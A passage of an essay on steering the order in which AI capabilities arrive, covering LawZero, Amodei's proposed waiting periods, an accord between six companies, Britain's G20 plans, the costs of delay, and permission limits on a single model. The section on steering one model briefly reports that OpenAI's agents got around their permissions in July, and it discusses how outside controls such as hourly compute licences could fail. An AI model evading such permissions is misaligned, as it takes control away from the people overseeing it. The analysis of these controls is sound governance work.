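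He expects companies that can't build larger models to make smaller ones "better, more diverse, and more specialized". If the aim is to influence the order of arrival, this may be the best argument for the limits, because a very specialised expert is much harder to turn into a general agent. But companies might instead put their effort into making small models more autonomous.

Aguirre points out that armies have never built forces of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. This shows that states can choose not to develop a technology. It is weaker evidence that companies would choose not to develop agents, because agents, unlike cloned soldiers, were already earning money.

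### Building something else first

LawZero, Bengio's organisation for building "Scientist AI", started in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much in less than three hours, based on Todd's July figure of $100 billion a year for the two combined.

LawZero doesn't need anyone's permission, and as a non-profit it doesn't need to sell agents. It is the most direct attempt to break the coupling that Bostrom worried about. But it can change the order only if its system becomes good enough for people to choose it over a general model. The guardrails it plans to offer first could make companies' agents safer and so persuade customers to give those agents more autonomy. That would be good for safety, but it wouldn't lengthen the interval.

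Forethought favours speeding up tools that help people predict events, reach agreements and check what others say. Two governments might use a forecasting system to see that both will regret a race, and another tool to find terms that each can verify. Unlike limits on computing, such tools can spread without a treaty or a law. Forethought argues plausibly that funders could make them arrive sooner, but gives no example of anyone deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive.

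A reader of Lizka's post objects that an authoritarian government that got the tools first could use its superior foresight to make its power permanent, without telling the public that the tools exist. A reply points out that checking whether a plan concentrates power is often easier than devising the plan, which should help defenders. But defenders can't check a plan they haven't seen. Wide access to the tools therefore matters as much as inventing them early, and a funder can require it from the start.

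### Slowing the leading developers

Employees of the AI companies have asked for a way to slow down without falling behind. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July with 1,171 signatures, warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks for American support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. Signing commits nobody to slow down, but Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments may be unable to cooperate if they wait for an emergency to start preparing.

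Dario Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Earlier calls for a pause made little sense to him, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous agents from the weak models of 2023. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

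Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

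In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a stronger law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities. It would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own, and has delayed one large training run by at least six weeks.

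The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though its model probably underestimates this slightly (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses little progress. A 14-day wait kept in force throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3½ to 5 months.

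A waiting period is therefore one of the few proposals that would lengthen the interval itself. By these estimates, the longer wait would add roughly 1½ to 3 months between AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work. The forecasts are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by releasing ten models in a row, each 5% better than the last, for a total improvement of 63%.

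Even the longer wait would give less than half of the extra year Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Britain wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would reach further than any company's promise. But governments could accept all four aims and still disagree about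 whether a particular agent is under control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute warns that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on stronger systems. Inspectors would therefore lack a dependable test even if everyone cooperated.

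### Why a delay might do harm

Competition puts a company that slows down alone at a large disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up a large part of a typical lead to gain the world a few days. A rule for all American companies would remove much of that disadvantage, but some agreements between rivals need government support to be legal. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them.

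Such a rule would still not bind foreign rivals. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that America's lead over China is far shorter than the delay he wants, and concludes that a long delay requires a deal with China. Both are probably right, so a short delay is feasible, but a long one depends on an agreement that may never come. Anthropic's strategy is to stay in the lead so that rivals copy its safety practices, though they may also copy its speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to this strategy but agrees with Amodei that America has room to take reasonable precautions.

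A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities after it ends. If the available computing power tripled each year during a two-year pause, developers would restart with nine times as much and might advance faster than if nobody had stopped. A waiting period largely avoids this because training and most research continue.

The objection that delay postpones AI's benefits is harder to dismiss. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About five million people die every month, and if autonomous AGI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay would mean half a million more deaths. Yet with eight billion people alive, that delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 16,000. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether delay makes AI safer at all. If it only lets a more reckless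 developer catch up, more people die waiting for the benefits and the risk of catastrophe rises.

Artificial experts could also provide some of AGI's benefits during the delay. Aguirre thinks tools can supply almost everything people want from AGI, which seems too optimistic for work that needs thousands of decisions a day but reasonable for medicine.

Companies already influence the order when they choose which tasks to train a model on and how much of their own research to hand over to it. Trying to change the order would therefore not be interfering with a natural process. If nobody else tries to steer it, the companies will keep doing so for their own reasons.

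### Steering one model that can do both

Even when one general model supplies both expertise and agency, people can still decide after training how much it may do on its own. A hospital could let Astra read liver tests and suggest treatments, and later let it order more blood tests, but never let it change a prescription without a doctor. The chips that Aguirre describes could enforce part of such a limit from outside the model. If each licence covered one hour of computing, a model able to work for a week would still stop every hour until a person renewed it. Renewals would take staff time, so a sensible rule would allow long licences for bookkeeping and short ones for drug orders.

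Permissions fail if the model can get around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or if customers can remove them. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will strip every removable guardrail from a model they can download. Permissions therefore work much better for models that run in a company's own data centres than for models that anyone can download.

Companies and governments can also choose which uses come first. Under Amodei's waiting period, a new model could help toxicologists on the day it was released but couldn't help build stronger AI for 60 to 90 days. This applies differential technological development to the uses of a single model. Enforcing it would require inspectors who can tell ordinary programming from AI research, which is difficult in a company whose programmers mostly do AI research. The rule would also have to stop rival developers from buying access to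 the model and using it for their own AI research.

Preparing institutions requires the least agreement. Britain has budgeted another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before its parliament would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. These measures would work without any rival slowing down, and they would be useful whether the next dangerous system is an artificial expert used by a criminal or an agent acting alone. The same is true of replacing weak ciphers, training people to check AI advice and settling who pays when an agent causes harm. But institutions may prepare too slowly. A hospital may need two years to change its procedures, and if METR's recent trend continued, the length of task that agents can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time.
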